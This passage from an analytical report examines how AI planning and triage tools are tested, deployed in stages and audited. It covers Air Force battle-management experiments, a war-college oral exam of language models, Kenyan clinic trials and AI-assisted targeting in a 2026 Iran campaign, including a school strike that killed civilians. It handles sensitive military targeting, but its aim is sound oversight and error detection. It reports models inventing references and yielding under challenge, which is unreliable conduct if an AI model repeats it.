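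The human score came from a deliberately hard test. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*) that the organisers gave operators unfamiliar problems, put them under stress and allowed one hour. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people forgot parts of it. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the text into a form its software could use. A commander therefore cannot use either score to predict how an experienced crew would perform on familiar work, or how software would perform with unprepared data.

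Public accounts of DASH-3 do not include the judges' names, whether the judges knew which plans came from software, or the number of plans. A score of 97% could mean 32 valid plans out of 33 or 970 out of 1,000. The true failure rate could be as high as 14% in the first case and about 4% in the second, even if every plan was an independent trial.

The published times are for generating plans, and Henley does not separately report how long people took to review them. One participant said some outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave crews a starting point, so finishing them would have taken more work. DASH-3 also did not show whether developers had fixed the cloud problem, because limits in the simulation meant staff had to announce weather effects such as airfield closures manually.

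The gap between 97% and 48% is a problem for human approval because people who lack the knowledge to write a valid plan may also miss the fault in a bad one, although judging a plan may be easier than writing one. Suppose a crew reviewing the best tool's plans rejects 80% of the invalid ones and 5% of the valid ones, or about 7 plans in 100 overall. If the crew then writes replacements that are valid 48% of the time, the final share of valid plans is 95.6%, lower than the tool achieves alone. If the crew instead takes another plan from the tool, also with a 97% chance of being valid, the share rises to 99.2%. An exercise therefore has to record what the crew does after rejecting a plan.

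### What officials concluded

Officials were more optimistic in press releases than in interviews. After DASH-2, Colonel Jonathan Zall said the experiment "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". Days later, General Claude told reporters that, "for the foreseeable future", people would need to keep checking whether the software's plans could work. He attributed some of the faults to the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks. In the release on DASH-3, Ohlund praised the tools' speed and quality and said his team had seen no hallucinations. In the later interview, he said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. He added that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

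These statements are compatible, because the optimistic ones are about generating options and the cautious ones are about relying on them. There is strong evidence that the tools generate options quickly. The case for relying on the tools depends on how well people catch the remaining errors, and the Air Force has not reported how well they do.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued for starting with narrow uses because operators in such cases still have a good idea of what the answer should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. DASH suggests a drawback to this approach, since software may help most where operators know least. A sergeant in DASH-2 told DefenseScoop that the tools proposed space and naval assets he would not have considered, but that he lacked the training to make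 full use of them.

### Results from 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for the three earlier tasks in one experiment, MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). One program proposed actions, a second matched them with weapons and a third added the supporting forces. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that each simulation combined programs from different companies. Linking programs makes the test harder because an error in one can carry into the next. If errors were independent, 91% of chains would be error-free when each program was right 97% of the time, but only 34% would be when each was right 70% of the time.

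Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions. He gave no figures for validity. The most specific result came from a captain quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. A week earlier, his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and with the tool it completed five or six in that time. The team had also had another week of practice by then.

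| Experiment | What the clock measured | Without tools | With tools | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | time to the team's decision | not published | not published | 7-fold |
| DASH-2 | time to produce a set of options | 16 minutes | 8 seconds | 120-fold |
| DASH-3 | time to produce courses of action | 19 minutes | under 1 minute | over 19-fold |
| MASH | time for a team to complete one task | 50–60 minutes | about 10 minutes | 5- to 6-fold |

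This comparison is rough because the tasks differ. The gain is fivefold to sevenfold where the measured time appears to include people's work, and much larger where it covers only the software.

The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that assessed crews' runs in real time, both with and without the companies' tools, but gives no figures for speed, validity or errors. Ohlund said future experiments would present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real command, but experts will find it harder to agree on which plans are valid.

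### An oral examination for language models

In early 2026, the US Army War College, which educates senior officers, gave four language models its oral examination by voice. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes this pilot, called MilBench. Examiners on three faculty panels chose two or three questions from the official list of 12, then improvised follow-ups. They graded each model on its use of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication. All four passed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 3.98 on a scale that runs to 4.33, while ChatGPT 5.2, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 averaged between 3.28 and 3.38.

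Claude led with every panel, so its advantage is probably real, but the statistical test overstates the certainty. It treats dozens of category grades as separate measurements when several come from the same examination. All eight examiners also knew they were grading AI. Those who frequently used language models tended to rate them lower than the one who used them occasionally. Boyce and colleagues recommend having examiners grade anonymous transcripts in future.

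The follow-up questions exposed faults that a single written answer might have hidden. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement process as current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. All four models got worse as the session went on, and Gemini's quality dropped after 10 to 15 minutes. The models also backed down when examiners challenged them, which limits the value of questioning a model as a check. If a model abandons correct answers as readily as wrong ones, the officer learns nothing when it agrees with a challenge. The examiners did not systematically test whether the models did this, which would require challenging known correct and known wrong answers equally often.

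MilBench measured knowledge and the ability to discuss it. The models did not have to follow a changing situation or decide by a deadline, and no officer had to act on what they said. Faster answers did not earn higher grades. Three models usually answered within a minute, while Claude, which did best, sometimes spoke for nine or ten minutes. Boyce and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses they saw make such systems unready for roles where leaders depend on them for high-stakes decisions. Newer versions have since replaced all four models.

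### Students who had to look for false claims

An earlier exercise at the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting focused on the user. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes how students used Hermes, an experimental language model, to plan ways of deterring an adversary. Scale AI had loaded Hermes with military doctrine, public intelligence and academic work. The company's staff taught students how to question the model and warned them about hallucinations. One of the main lessons was that falsification, the attempt to prove a claim wrong, remained a human responsibility.

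A student who asks the model how a country uses its diesel submarines can look for a passage in that country's doctrine that contradicts the answer. This is a better test than asking the model for supporting evidence, because a false claim often has some evidence in its favour. The students had time for this search because they were planning operations short of war, but an officer with a fleeting target would not.

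The organisers recorded the students' questions and discussed the exercise with them informally, which showed what planners wanted from a model, including help with economic links between countries and with enemy doctrine. The article does not report how many of the model's claims were false, how many of those the students caught or how long they took, and no comparison group worked without Hermes. Tadross also worked for Scale AI. The exercise is therefore useful as a method of training, but it does not show that the training works.

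### An exercise that could answer the question

With much the same staff and simulators it uses for DASH, the Air Force could test whether a crew makes more good decisions in time with a language model than without one, and whether the crew's approval stops the model's errors.

Once the developers had finished the tool, the organisers would freeze it and test it on problems the developers had never seen. The data would be in the same form as in real use, and the measured time would include any reformatting that people had to do first.

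Each crew would solve some problems with the tool and some without it. The organisers would randomly choose which problems to assign to each condition and which condition came first, so that practice and difficulty affected both about equally. They would also score the tool's top-ranked plan with no human review. This would take no crew time and would let them check whether having a crew approve plans leads to better results than using the tool alone.

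The clock would run from when the problem arrived until the crew approved a decision, including time spent reading options, rejecting them and asking for new ones. Crews would face deadlines of 2, 10 and 30 minutes, and a decision after the deadline would count as late however good it was.

On randomly chosen problems, the organisers would plant an error in the tool's recommendation, such as an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud. Unlike in real use, nobody would need to withdraw the bad plan. The organisers would record whether the crew noticed the error and when. If crews searching at a steady rate found half of the errors within 90 seconds, the mean time to find one would be about 2.2 minutes. Commanders could use that figure to work out how long checking is worthwhile. The organisers would also use recommendations known to be right to measure how often crews rejected good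 advice.

Two experts who took no part in the exercise would separately score each approved plan against criteria written in advance. Someone would first put all the plans into the same format, so that style did not reveal which crews had used the tool. If the experts often disagreed, the organisers would have to improve the criteria before trusting a small difference between the groups.

Such an exercise needs many crews. Suppose the tool raises the share of good, timely decisions from 60% to 75% at one of the deadlines. The organisers would need about 150 independent problems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. If each crew solves 10 problems in each group, and results from the same crew have a correlation of 0.1, they would need 285 problems in each group, and therefore 29 crews. With three deadlines, each crew would solve 60 problems and need up to 14 hours.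 At five minutes per plan, scoring would take the experts about 290 hours in total. The Air Force could spread this over several sprints, as long as it kept the tool and the scoring criteria the same.

Planted errors need a large sample too. If one in ten of the tool's recommendations contained a planted error, the 29 crews would meet 29 errors between them at each deadline. Catching 23 of those would be consistent with a true detection rate from about 60% to 92%. Planting more errors would narrow that range but could make the crews unusually suspicious. The organisers could give some crews more errors than others and measure how much difference it makes.

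## How can a model be put into service in stages?

Nobody gets hurt in an exercise, and the people taking part know it, so later evidence has to come from real work. In staged deployment, an organisation widens a model's use step by step, with a test to pass before each step. The aim is to find each kind of fault while it can still do little harm. For a model that proposes urgency levels in an emergency department, the steps might look like this:

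| Step | Question | Measure | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Is the model good enough to try? | Errors against expert ratings and patients' outcomes | It misses no more urgent patients than staff do | A new version gives different answers |
| Silent deployment | Do accuracy and speed hold up on today's patients? | Missed urgent patients and late answers | Both stay below limits set in advance | Either exceeds its limit, or the records system changes |
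| Advice in low-stakes cases | Do staff read the advice and use it well? | Responses to right and wrong advice, time per case | Staff follow good advice and reject most bad advice | Staff ignore the advice or approve everything |
| Limited live use | Do decisions improve? | Errors with and without advice | Errors fall and serious harm does not rise | Misses reach a set number, or advice may have harmed someone |
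| Wider use | Do the results hold elsewhere? | The same measures at each site | Staff renew the evidence before it expires | Any site exceeds a limit |

A military headquarters could first test a model on old targeting problems, then try it on supply planning before any work that leads to a strike. In peacetime the headquarters has few live targets on which to run the model silently, so some of the silent runs have to take place during exercises.

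### Past cases

Tests on past cases are quick and cannot harm patients. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* gave seven language models the arrival notes of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. It compared the models' urgency levels with those that 25 emergency physicians had assigned. The best model, DeepSeek v3.1, chose the same level as the physicians in 59.4% of cases according to the results table, but 61.7% according to the abstract.

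The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek scored 0.467. Gemini 2.5 scored 0.465 even though it matched the physicians exactly in only 43.6% of cases, probably because its errors were smaller.

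DeepSeek also gave an unusable answer in 9.6% of cases, for example by naming a clinic that does not exist, and the study left those cases out. If those cases count as failures, as they would on a busy shift, DeepSeek matched the physicians in about 54% of all cases.

Agreement with physicians is an imperfect standard because physicians make mistakes too. If they are right 85% of the time, a model that is always right will agree with them in only 85% of cases. The physicians could also see the patients, while the models had only the notes.

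Wong and Wong checked their triage system against what later happened to patients. The system consults Hong Kong's triage guidelines and 3,000 other cases from the same hospital before it answers. Of 130 patients who turned out to be seriously ill, it had rated 124 as high risk, compared with 117 for the nurses who first saw them. A hospital that scored the system only on agreement with those nurses would have counted some of its correct ratings as errors. Outcomes can also mislead, since a patient may do well because a nurse gave them priority.

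Past records can also make a model look better than it is, because someone has already asked the right questions and written down the answers. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models conversations between nurses and patients a piece at a time. At every point in the conversation, all six agreed less with the correct levels than on completed records. The best model reached a weighted kappa of 0.295, while three expert clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929 on the same conversations. A language model wrote 425 of the 475 conversations, so results on real ones may differ.

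The same caution applies to more impressive results. Harrison's *AI in the Emergency Department* describes a study in *Science* in which a model read notes from a Boston emergency department. At triage, it named the right diagnosis or a closely related one in 67% of cases, compared with 50% and 55% for two doctors. Medical Brief quotes a warning that the study does not show that AI is safe for routine use. Naming a diagnosis also differs from deciding who should be seen first.

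### Silent deployment

Silent deployment, also called shadow mode, means running a model on live cases while hiding its outputs from decision-makers. This tests the model on current patients and unfinished notes without letting its errors mislead anyone. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* adds that testers should use this stage to look for bias between patient groups. They should also record how the system handles deliberately difficult inputs before decision-makers see its advice.

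*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, covering 1,052 admissions. The model predicted whether a child with heart disease would stay in hospital for more than three days. It was a random forest, a conventional prediction program that combines many decision trees, so the result is not direct evidence about language models.

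The model's accuracy fell from 88% on past cases to 77.6% in silent running, so its error rate nearly doubled. Rigny and colleagues call the two results consistent, but a hospital with a 15% error limit would have stopped at this stage. Monthly accuracy varied by about two percentage points, no more than would be expected by chance with around 175 admissions a month. The model was therefore less accurate on new patients from the start, with no sign that it was getting worse.

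*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 20 studies, also reports that some tools performed worse when researchers moved from past records to live testing at several sites. Some of those tools still reduced deaths among high-risk patients, so a tool can lose accuracy and still be useful. Only eight of the 20 studies tested a tool on live or new cases.

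Someone has to judge whether a triage level was right, whereas the length of a hospital stay eventually becomes known. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* describes a method used at a hospital in Riyadh. A physician triaged each patient as usual, and a research assistant then gave the same information to ChatGPT. When the two disagreed, a senior doctor judged the case without seeing either answer. This saves the senior doctor's time but misses every case in which the physician and the model made the same mistake. Having the senior doctor also judge a random sample of the cases where they agreed would reveal some of those mistakes.

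**Silent deployment cannot show how people will respond to the advice, because they don't see it.** In August 2026, *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* reported a pilot of the SHAKED system in a hospital emergency department. Staff integrated it safely, but their use of it fell steadily over four weeks. A silent run would not have revealed this decline.

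A silent run also cannot show how acting on the model's outputs would change later cases. If the model moved 20 patients a day up the queue, the patients they passed would wait longer, but during a silent run the queue stays as the nurses arranged it. Similarly, an enemy who loses one launcher may hide the others, so the next targets will look different from those in the silent run.

Once staff act on the advice, the model's accuracy also becomes harder to measure. If a model warns that a patient will deteriorate and a doctor then prevents it, the warning looks like a false alarm. One solution is to keep hiding the advice in a random share of cases, as a chain of clinics in Kenya did.

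### What happened when clinicians saw the advice

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship, see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check visit records for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced it.

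The first version, in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician asked. Penda's quality team examined 100 random cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. By the rule of three, the true rate of harmful advice could still have been as high as 3%. Clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

The second version checked every visit automatically. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red alert that the clinician had to acknowledge. From January to April 2025, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode.

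Live use revealed problems that earlier tests had missed. With many clinicians working at once, responses became too slow to be useful, and engineers had to rewrite the software to get the average below three seconds. A silent run at full volume could have caught this if someone had measured the delays. In the first month, clinicians who saw red alerts left nearly as many of the problems uncorrected as those who did not see them, which a silent run could not have shown. Penda then coached clinicians and gave each of them feedback on their own record, after which they corrected many more of the problems.

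Independent doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. However, the doctors saw only the written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so better notes may explain part of the difference. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it.

A separate randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed 9,691 patients of 103 Penda clinicians for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did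 not show that patients did better with the tool. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

A panel of family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases and mostly or definitely safe in 918. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases. The panel considered 716 of the clinicians' choices unjustified, and most of those must have involved good advice that clinicians did not follow in full. Relying on the tool too little was a larger problem in these clinics than overreliance, which dominates the laboratory studies.

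An independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. The board found no sign of harm from the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues note that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Penda sees over 1,000 patients a day, so wider use could reach that number in about three months if someone continued to follow up with patients. The trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care, so its findings may not apply to them.

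### A gate with numbers

A gate is the test between two steps. Suppose an emergency department sees 200 patients a day, of whom 20 are urgent (level 1 or 2). The hospital wants to know whether a model that has passed a test on past cases can move from silent deployment to advising nurses. It counts as a miss if the model puts an urgent patient at level 3 or a less urgent level, or takes more than 30 seconds to answer.

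The hospital wants 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 5% of urgent patients. In Wong and Wong's study, the nurses' first ratings missed 10%. The hospital can have that confidence if the model misses at most nine of 311 urgent patients in a test. A model that misses 2% of urgent patients would pass this test 90% of the time.

The test takes 16 days. Two senior nurses rate every arrival without seeing the model's answers, which takes each of them about 107 hours at two minutes per patient. Wong and Wong's system would fail on speed because it needs about a minute per case. It also had 6 misses among 130 patients, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 9%.

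If the model passes, the hospital first lets nurses see its advice for minor injuries. Next, the hospital shows the advice on all patients to a random half of the nurses. The advice can raise a patient's urgency level but never lower it, and the nurse still decides. A wrong answer can make other patients wait, but it cannot by itself send an urgent patient to the back of the queue. A nurse may still feel reassured when the model gives no warning. Even at the 5% limit, the model could miss one urgent patient a day, so nurses must keep assessing patients themselves.

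Under the rollback rule, the hospital hides the advice again once the model misses six patients in any block of 100 urgent patients. A model that misses 2% would trigger this rule in 1.5% of blocks, or about once a year. If an update raised the miss rate to 10%, the sixth miss would come after about 60 urgent patients on average, or three days. The hospital also hides the advice immediately if the advice may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The nurse in charge can switch the advice off without asking anyone, but restarting it requires a new test on 311 urgent patients.

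Staff also have to test the switch. During the Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave AI Consult to clinicians who were not supposed to have it.

Before wider use, the hospital compares the two halves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% in the share of urgent patients that nurses miss, it needs about 435 such patients in each half. That takes six weeks, or longer if some nurses are consistently better than others. Including the silent run, the process takes at least two months.

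### The dispute over pace

The Department of War wants to be able to move faster than that. Its January 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* requires officials to arrange deliveries from AI companies so that the department can field the newest models within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). It also makes a supplier's ability to meet that schedule a main criterion for buying models. The department must be able to deploy a model within 30 days, but it does not have to use every model for every task by then.

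The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

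President Trump reinforced the policy in June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from governance first to adoption first. But the memorandum sets no 30-day deadline for fielding models, and it requires testing and evaluation. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for review. Suppliers may not materially change a model without the government's knowledge and approval, which would keep test results from going out of date unnoticed.

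The argument for deploying quickly is that people also die when deployment is delayed. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda, or about 1,800 a month. The effect on patients is less certain. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. At 30,000 visits a month, the best estimate implies 150 more treatment failures for each month of delay, but the tool could prevent as many as 390 a month or cause 30. The Pentagon makes a similar argument in its strategy about falling behind an enemy but gives no estimate of the losses.

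Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that rushing a model into service defeats its own purpose, because if nobody has mapped how the model fails, operators learn to distrust it and stop using it. They also point to 2003, when Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq and killed three people. The crews had learned to trust the largely automatic system and had no way to question it when its assumptions failed.

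The Patriot case is better evidence that operators trust a system too much when no one has worked out where it fails than that they trust it too little. Penda's clinicians ignored good advice even after a reassuring safety review, so testing alone does not create trust. But both cases support the critics' main point that operators need to know when a system is likely to be wrong.

### Can limited early use satisfy both sides?

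Kane and Chaudhry would let new models onto military networks quickly under provisional security approval, with a separate, independent test of whether each model does its job. A new model could run silently from the day of its release and summarise supply reports within a month, while the previous model kept the targeting work. This fits the wording of the 30-day rule. Richard and colleagues, who call the decision to field such a system "a continuing act", also favour fielding in stages because some evidence can only come from service.

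The harm from waiting to use a new model depends on how much better it is than the current one. Suppose the hospital's current model misses 3% of urgent patients and a new one would probably miss 2%. A two-month wait would then lead to 12 extra misses among 1,200 urgent patients. If the new model instead missed 10%, using it for those two months would cause 84 extra misses. Using the new model immediately, without monitoring, is therefore better than waiting only if the chance that it misses 10% is below one in eight.

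The rollback rule would stop the bad model after about 60 urgent patients, by which time it would have caused about four extra misses. Immediate use would then be better on average unless the chance of a bad model was above about three in four. This estimate counts all misses as equal and ignores any lasting loss of trust, but it shows how valuable a fast, reliable way to stop a model can be.

The calculation depends on staff discovering misses within days. A hospital can catch them that quickly by having senior nurses review each day's patients. After a strike, it may take months to learn that it hit the wrong building, and nobody can reverse the decision. Early use with firm limits can therefore satisfy both sides for triage and routine staff work, but a new model should pass the full test before it advises on strikes.

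The limits also have to hold when people want to ignore or waive them. The strategy's goal is to give three million people access to leading models, and some will use them for tasks that nobody has approved. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and effect on missions, and usage can rise while people accept wrong answers. A gate that the department sets for itself is not a legal requirement, so the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive it. Congress could prevent that by putting the gate into law.

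## What can be audited after decisions have been made?

An audit is meant to find out which of a model's past outputs were wrong. A hospital or a headquarters needs this information before it can withdraw a failing model. Auditors can spend an hour on an output that a nurse or an officer had to judge in 30 seconds, but they can use only what somebody saved at the time.

### What to record

| Entry for each output | What an auditor can check with it |
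|---|---|
| Model version, settings and stored memory | Whether earlier test results applied |
| Request and source documents, with dates | Whether the answer matched its sources, and whether those were current |
| Full output | What the person had to read |
| Time the output appeared | Whether it came within the decision window |
| Time of approval or rejection | How long the person had to check it |
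| Changes before approval | Which errors people corrected |
| Reason for any rejection | Whether the output was wrong, late or merely unwanted |
| Outcome | What happened next |

Software can save everything about a decision except the reason and the outcome without slowing anyone down. A reviewer who rejects a recommendation can record the reason in about a second by pressing a button marked "wrong", "too late" or "not needed". Without that reason, an auditor cannot tell a bad recommendation from a good one that arrived after the launcher had driven away.

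The system has to save the model's output, because running the same request again may produce different text. It also has to save copies of the source documents as they were when the model used them. If it saves only a link to a patient's notes and a doctor later adds an allergy, an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model overlooked it.

The time between an output's display and its approval is the longest anyone could have spent checking it. An officer who approves an output after 20 seconds may have read it closely or not at all, but cannot have compared it with five reports that each take two minutes to read.

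Auditors should judge each output before they learn the outcome. Someone who knows that a patient collapsed in the waiting room will find warning signs in the notes that a careful nurse could reasonably have discounted.

### Why auditors should sample accepted outputs at random

Auditors can most easily find outputs that led to a complaint, an injury or an inquiry. These outputs help them work out what went wrong, but an error rate based on them is misleading because many wrong outputs go unnoticed.

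Suppose a triage model rates 10,000 patients and nurses accept 9,500 of the ratings. Forty of the patients with accepted ratings get worse while waiting, which reveals that their ratings were wrong. That is an error rate of 0.4% among accepted ratings. Auditors then check a random sample of 475 accepted ratings, one in 20, and find 10 wrong. This implies about 200 wrong ratings among the 9,500, or 2.1%, five times the first figure. Many of the other errors may have been overtriage, which is hard to notice because the patient sees a doctor early while other people wait longer.

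The auditors should sample the rejected ratings too. If they examine 100 of the 500 and find that the model was wrong in 60, nurses probably stopped about 300 errors in total. The nurses' detection rate is then

errors rejected / (errors rejected + errors accepted) = 300 / (300 + 200) = 60%

They also rejected about 200 of the model's 9,500 correct ratings, or 2.1%. Planting errors can provide the same two rates, but an audit measures them on the model's own mistakes and doesn't require showing a nurse false advice.

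The estimate is rough because ten errors in 475 ratings are consistent with a true error rate between about 1.0% and 3.8%, which would put the detection rate anywhere from 45% to 75%. At ten minutes each, the 575 reviews take about 96 hours, and narrowing the range would take many more.

Auditors can check a larger share of dangerous cases than of other cases if they weight the results when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose they examine all 100 strikes near protected sites and find 4 errors, then examine 100 of the other 900 strikes and find 1. Because they examined one in nine of those other strikes, they count that error as nine. The estimated error rate is then 13 in 1,000, or 1.3%. Without the weighting, 5 errors in 200 audited strikes would give 2.5%.

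Nobody should know which outputs auditors will sample until the decisions have been made, or reviewers may take extra care with those outputs. Auditors also have to look for outcomes themselves, because there may be no report of who was inside a building destroyed by a strike, and no outcome to observe after an officer rejects one. They may need new evidence for each sampled case, such as later images of the site.

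### Why a wrong answer looked acceptable

An audit can also examine how an output would strike the person reading it. The method that Nias and colleagues propose, called Project Comprehension, does this without scoring whether the answer was correct. Reviewers rate each answer from 1 to 5 on six scales:

- how clearly it communicates uncertainty
- how plausible and coherent it seems
- how well it helps the reader understand
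- how clearly it indicates its sources and assumptions
- how well it supports action
- how far it justifies further questions

The researchers applied the scales to 240 answers. Some prompts involved deciding whether an approaching object was a ship, or whether to engage or withdraw on meeting another vessel. Answers averaged 2.2 for communicating uncertainty and 2.4 for indicating their sources and assumptions, compared with 3.4 to 4.2 on the other four scales. Thirty-five answers (about 15%) were polished but gave little sign of their basis. A hurried officer might well accept such an answer, which an auditor would then struggle to trace.

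Reviewers often disagreed: on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement on the six scales ranged from 0.04 to 0.23, while researchers usually look for at least 0.67. Nias and colleagues attribute this partly to real ambiguity in the answers and warn that few reviewers rated the same ones. Either way, one auditor's rating of one answer is weak evidence. Averages over many answers are more useful, for instance for checking whether a new display of sources makes the basis of answers clearer. The study did not test whether poorly sourced answers were wrong more often, so auditors cannot yet use its scores to find errors.

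### Maven in the 2026 Iran campaign

According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven platform to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They report 13,000 strikes in 38 days and an operational tempo more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

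A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not prove that anyone rushed the checks, because many people can work at once. If each target needed ten minutes of one person's time, seven people on duty around the clock could check them all. The programme has since reported 5,000 targets in a day, which would take 35 people, and intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would take 167. An auditor would therefore need to know how many people reviewed the targets and how long each review lasted.

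The last public accuracy figures for Maven come from evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. As of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures predate the campaign in Iran and measure object recognition, not a language model's choice of targets, so they do not show that 40% of the targets there were mistakes. Kane and Chaudhry argue that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct. Classified assessments may exist, but no current public accuracy figure contradicts this claim.

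Auditors could have made a first estimate of the error rate while the campaign was still under way by checking a random sample of targets. If they had checked 100 of the first day's 1,000 targets and found no errors, they could have said with 95% confidence that at most 28 of the 1,000 were wrong. If each target took one auditor an hour to check, ten auditors could have finished in ten hours. Any particular strike would have had only a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample, so inquiries into known disasters would still have been necessary.

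### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that it killed 168 children and 14 adults.

The available evidence points mainly to old intelligence. Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a preliminary finding that the New York Times reported and Futurism relayed. The Washington Post (2026) also traced the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. The military believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier,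 but others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share data.

Accounts differ on the part AI played. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed humans. O'Connor cites media reports of ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the Pentagon's testing, also say the evidence points to wider failures in targeting rather than a distinct AI error. Nobody has publicly shown that a model made a mistake in this case.

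Software can contribute to a mistake that is attributed to human error. If a program ranks a site without showing how old the intelligence on it is, an officer may mistakenly approve a strike that a better display might have prevented. To find out whether anything like that happened at Minab, an auditor would need to know whether Maven or Claude proposed or ranked the site, what sources and dates appeared on the screen, whether the analyst's note was in a database the software could read, and how long the approval took.

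A fixed rule could have sent the target back if it was last confirmed more than, say, a year earlier, provided that the database stored that date. Comparing the target with its source would not have caught this kind of error, because the source itself was outdated.

Investigators were finding evidence of outdated intelligence within a week of the strike, and the findings of an independent investigation reached Central Command in April, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. An official told the station that the later delay came from having to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers. That may justify a late final report, but staff can use a provisional finding at once. Within days of the strike, they could have searched the remaining target list for entries just as old.

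By early July, more than 120 days after the Iran school strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings of the investigation, the Associated Press (2026) reported. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release them (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but it had still not done so by 26 November.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up that kind of error. He also said that a military cannot tell whether its tools make things better or worse if it does not assess the effects afterwards. Lewis added that militaries rarely get features for preventing civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

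### Approval at speed in two earlier systems

Two older cases show why an auditor needs more than proof that a person approved. Neither system was a language model.

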